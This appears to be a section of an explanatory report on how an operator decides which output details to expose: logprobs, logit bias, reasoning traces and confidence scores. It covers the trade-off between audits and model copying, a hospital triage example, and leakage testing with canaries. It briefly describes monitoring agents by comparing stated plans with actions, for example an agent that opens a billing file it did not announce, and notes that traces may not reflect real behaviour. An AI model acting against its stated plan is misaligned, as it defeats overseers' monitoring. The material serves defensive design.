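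## How should an operator decide which details to release?

Sanitization makes some answers worse, and an operator can measure how much by comparing answers with and without it. Removing detail from responses mainly hinders the developers who check a model's answers and the outsiders who test it, so ordinary users may never notice the harm.

### What less detailed responses cost

Developers use logprobs to decide which answers to trust. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer asked what could replace them for rating answers built from retrieved documents, and the reply included no substitute.

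Published measurements of this loss seem scarce, but an invented example shows how it can arise. An assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and staff have time to check 200 answers. If they check the 200 with the lowest confidence and find 70 of the errors, 30 wrong answers reach users. Without confidence scores, they have to pick 200 at random and will find about 20 errors, so about 80 reach users. The benefit of the scores depends on how well low confidence predicts mistakes, which varies between models and tasks.

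Withholding logprobs can cost honest developers more than it costs an attacker. Without logprobs, both can still estimate the model's confidence by repeating each question. But a developer who sends every question 20 times pays 20 times as much, while an attacker pays extra only for the few records of interest.

Logprobs also make rare mistakes easier to measure. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of answering "safe" when asked about a dangerous combination of drugs. An evaluator who can see that token's logprob can read that probability from a single response, while one who sees only text needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

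Logit bias gives developers a precise way to steer a model. A hospital that wants its assistant to err on the side of caution could add 1 to the logit of "emergency", which would raise a 20 percent probability to about 40 percent. Without that setting, the hospital has to ask for caution in the prompt and test how the model responds.

Visible reasoning helps developers supervise agents. OWASP recommends logging an agent's stated plan alongside its actions so that monitoring software can flag a mismatch. If an agent writes that it will check a kidney result and then opens the patient's billing file, a developer with the full reasoning trace can see the problem, but a short summary might leave out the plan. OWASP also cautions that a trace is text the model wrote and may not match the computation behind its actions, so a reassuring trace doesn't prove that the agent behaved well.

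Customers may also want the trace to check their bills. If a bill lists 6,000 reasoning tokens and the response contains only a 100-word summary, the customer has to trust the provider's count.

### The case for restriction and the case for access

In explaining why it limits access to Claude's reasoning, Anthropic argues that a copied model can gain new abilities without also gaining the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. It adds that tying encrypted reasoning to one account helps protect any private information in a shared or leaked transcript.

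One reason to release detailed outputs is that outsiders can't easily check a provider's claims without them. Cooper and colleagues could calculate how likely open models were to reproduce a book. Ahmed and colleagues had only text from commercial models, so they couldn't tell how much GPT-4.1 had memorized beyond what they extracted. Hiding probabilities hinders auditors looking for leaks as well as attackers trying to exploit them.

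The two sides often have different amounts of data in mind. Anthropic alleges copying campaigns of millions of exchanges, while an auditor may need only thousands. A provider could therefore allow an audit and still block a copying campaign, except perhaps when the copier wants only a narrow skill.

Current restrictions also create work for customers who have no interest in copying. On the affected Claude models, a program gets an error if it changes the conversation that came before an encrypted block of reasoning. Some programs do this for ordinary reasons, for example to save space by summarising old messages, to insert reminders or to change an agent's tools partway through a task. Developers can have the API drop the blocks instead, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, and recommends it only as a stopgap. Anthropic offers its own features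 for summarising conversations and changing an agent's tools, both still in beta. Leaving earlier messages unchanged does save customers time and money, because the API can reuse cached prompts more often.

Wrongly blocked requests are another drawback, and customers may have to pay for some of them. A hospital that takes requests from patients with urgent symptoms needs to pass those requests to a nurse whenever the model returns nothing.

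### Giving some people more detail

Under tiered access, vetted researchers or customers receive more detail than the public. OWASP recommends setting permissions by role and purpose, and MITRE recommends verifying users' identities before they can use a live model. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025) suggests that vetting users or organisations can make monitoring more effective, particularly if they know they will lose access for breaking the rules.

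Carlini and colleagues tested OpenAI's models with the company's permission, and their work shows what such cooperation can achieve. A standing programme could go further by letting auditors run tests on the provider's own computers and take away only the results. They could see complete lists of logprobs but could not train a model on them elsewhere.

Tiered access creates its own risks. OWASP points out that authorised users can misuse their access, and that attackers can steal their accounts. An account with access to full logprobs would be an especially attractive target. The provider also has a conflict of interest if it chooses its own auditors, since it could reject its critics. Researchers without an institution behind them may find it hard to pass the checks.

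Anthropic has used account age as a rough measure of trust. On four of its models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the ban on changing earlier messages applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. This exempted established customers, but it could make older accounts more valuable to attackers.

### What the main guidance asks

MITRE's advice on output obfuscation, updated in July 2026, is to return only what the application requires. Depending on the use, an operator might withhold or round confidence scores, logits, class rankings, embeddings and other details about the model. The advice covers predictive AI, such as classifiers. Its stated aims are to make models harder to study, copy and fool, and it doesn't mention protecting training records. For generative AI, MITRE recommends guardrails, which check prompts, retrieved documents and replies for sensitive content.

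MITRE also recommends combining short-term rate limits with longer-term quotas for each user, organisation or device. It acknowledges that these limits may not stop attacks that need few requests, and that attackers may spread requests over several accounts. NIST adds that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around query limits, and warns that limiting logprobs, logit bias and the number of queries may restrict beneficial uses.

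OWASP advises operators to hide confidence scores unless users need them, as in medical decision support. Even then, it recommends giving only the minimum detail, for instance by rounding the scores. It warns that label-only attacks will still work, and recommends testing how much protection the change gives instead of assuming it.

For language model applications, OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* recommends masking sensitive content, limiting each user and process to the data it needs, and adding noise to data or outputs. It says that instructions in the system prompt can help, but attackers may bypass them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to define categories of data that staff must never enter, such as passwords, customers' personal information and sensitive casework. A hospital can ban staff from entering passwords, but a triage assistant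 can't work without some health information.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national regulators' decisions consistent, applied this rule to AI in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* covers both developing and deploying models. A hospital therefore needs a reason for every piece of personal data it puts in a prompt.

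The opinion also explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, since the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. The chance of extracting a person's data directly from the model and the chance of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, must both be insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and what other information is available.

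This test is demanding because both chances must be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average. Limiting outputs can reduce what people learn through queries, but may do nothing to stop someone who has a copy of the model. Rounding scores alone therefore can't make a model anonymous. The EDPB adds that regulators may expect different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. Even if a model is anonymous, the GDPR still applies to the personal data in its prompts.

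### A triage assistant, field by field

Suppose a hospital builds a triage assistant. Patients describe their symptoms in an app, and a language model run by an outside provider asks questions and gives advice. A classifier that the hospital trained on its own emergency records then assigns one of four levels of urgency, and a nurse reviews the result. The hospital might make these choices about what to send to the language model:

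| Prompt field | Who needs it | What it could reveal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and patient number | Hospital software, to file the result | The patient's identity | Drop, and reattach inside the hospital |
| Date of birth | The model, but only as an age | Identity, combined with other details | Coarsen to years, or weeks for a baby |
| Home address | An ambulance crew | Identity | Drop |
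| Symptoms and when they began | The model | Illness, and sometimes identity | Keep, with names and numbers masked |
| Medicines | The model, for some symptoms | Past diagnoses | Restrict to those relevant to the symptoms |
| Pregnancy | The model, for some symptoms | Something the patient may have told nobody | Restrict to cases where it matters |
| Earlier doctors' notes | The nurse, occasionally | Much of the patient's medical history | Drop |
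| Triage instructions | The model | The hospital's methods | Keep, without passwords or keys |

The hospital has to choose the rules for restricted fields carefully. For example, software could add a patient's blood thinners to the prompt whenever the patient reports a head injury, because these drugs increase the risk of bleeding. If the rule missed one of the drugs, the model might underestimate the danger. The hospital can look for such gaps by running past cases through the assistant with and without each field and counting the emergencies the assistant misses.

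The rules should also depend on the patient's symptoms, not on the secret. If the assistant asks about pregnancy only when the patient's record mentions it, the question reveals what the record says. The assistant can avoid this by asking every patient who reports abdominal pain and might be pregnant.

The response needs similar decisions:

| Response field | Who needs it | What it could reveal | Decision |
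|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency level | The patient and the nurse | Something about training records | Keep |
| Confidence in that level | The nurse | More about training records | Coarsen to "clear" or "borderline", for the nurse only |
| All class scores and logprobs | The hospital's testing team | Training records, and details of the models | Restrict to that team |
| Advice | The patient and the nurse | Anything in the prompt | Keep, with a check for private data |
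| Reasoning | Developers investigating a mistake | Anything in the prompt | Restrict to those developers |
| Token and cache counts | Staff who check the bills | Prompt length, and whether someone sent the text before | Restrict to those staff |
| Detailed error messages | Developers | What the filters block | Restrict, and give patients a general message |
| Timing and size of the reply | Nobody, though patients want a quick answer | The topic, to an eavesdropper | Coarsen by sending complete replies in a few standard sizes |

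The confidence score is the hardest detail to decide on, because nurses may need it to choose which cases to check first. Two bands may be enough for that, but the cutoff between them affects how much they leak. In the earlier example with eight patients, the attacker classified seven correctly from exact scores and five from labels alone. If "clear" means a score above 0.90, the attacker still gets seven right from the bands, because the attacker would have chosen the same cutoff. A cutoff of 0.80 reduces this to six, and 0.50 reduces it to five. The hospital should therefore test how much the bands leak at several cutoffs that would work for the nurses, and keep the bands out of the patient's app.

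OWASP lists medical triage among the services where a rate limit could block an essential function. The hospital could therefore allow 20 assessments per account each day and send any further ones to a nurse. This would slow an attacker with one account without making patients wait until the next day for help.

Logs can undo many of these choices by storing what the response leaves out. For retrieved documents, OWASP recommends logging an identifier and a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the text) instead of the text itself. Investigators can then identify the document the model received without keeping another copy. Hashing wouldn't protect an eight-digit patient number, because anyone with the log could hash all 100 million possible numbers and look for a match. The hospital should leave such numbers out of the log or use a secret key to calculate the hash.

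### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Dropped fields are the easiest to test. The hospital can change the address in a test patient's record, run the same conversation up to the next request, and check that the software sends the provider exactly the same text. Any difference shows that the address still affects the prompt. Repeating this for every dropped field and many test patients would find most mistakes without attacking the model.

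The operator must then have someone try to infer sensitive information from the details that remain. NIST recommends that people who propose a defence also try to break it, because many defences look strong until someone tries an attack their designers hadn't foreseen. The tester should know the masking rules, the query limits and the threshold between the confidence bands. They should also have several accounts and combine everything a real user would see, including error messages and timing. For membership inference, the tester's attack should perform at least as well as the gap attack described earlier.

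The hospital can measure leakage from the classifier with canaries, which are artificial records that are easy to recognise. It could create 200 fake patients, add a random half of them to the training data for a test copy of the classifier, and ask the tester which ones it added. Suppose the tester correctly names 30 of the 100 that were in the data and wrongly names one of the 100 that weren't. Differential privacy with δ = 0 limits the ratio between these two rates to e^ε. The ratio here is 30, so ε would be at least 3.4.

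That figure would be unreliable, because one false alarm in 100 is consistent with a true rate of almost 5 percent. The hospital would need many more canaries to be confident in it. Such tests are useful even for a classifier with a formal privacy guarantee, since operators often choose a large ε to keep their results accurate. NIST gives the example of the 2020 US census, which used ε = 19.61. A guarantee that loose rules out very little, so a test may reveal more about the actual risk.

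NIST also recommends measuring protection and usefulness together. The hospital might get results like these, which are invented:

| What the nurse sees | Attack accuracy (%) | Emergencies missed per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 70 | 5 |
| "Clear" or "borderline" | 61 | 5 |
| Urgency level only | 58 | 9 |

The hospital can rule out exact scores, because the bands leak less and miss no more emergencies. To choose between the other two options, it has to judge whether a three-point drop in attack accuracy is worth four more missed emergencies. Most hospitals would presumably keep the bands. Before doing so, the hospital should also check the results for patients with unusual records, because an average can hide them.

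According to the EDPB, passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks included in that test. Regulators may ask who ran the tests, when, how and with what results. If the hospital claims that its classifier is anonymous but can't show that its measures work, a regulator may find that the hospital has broken the GDPR's accountability rule. The hospital should repeat the tests whenever it retrains the classifier or the provider changes the language model, because either change can create a new leak.
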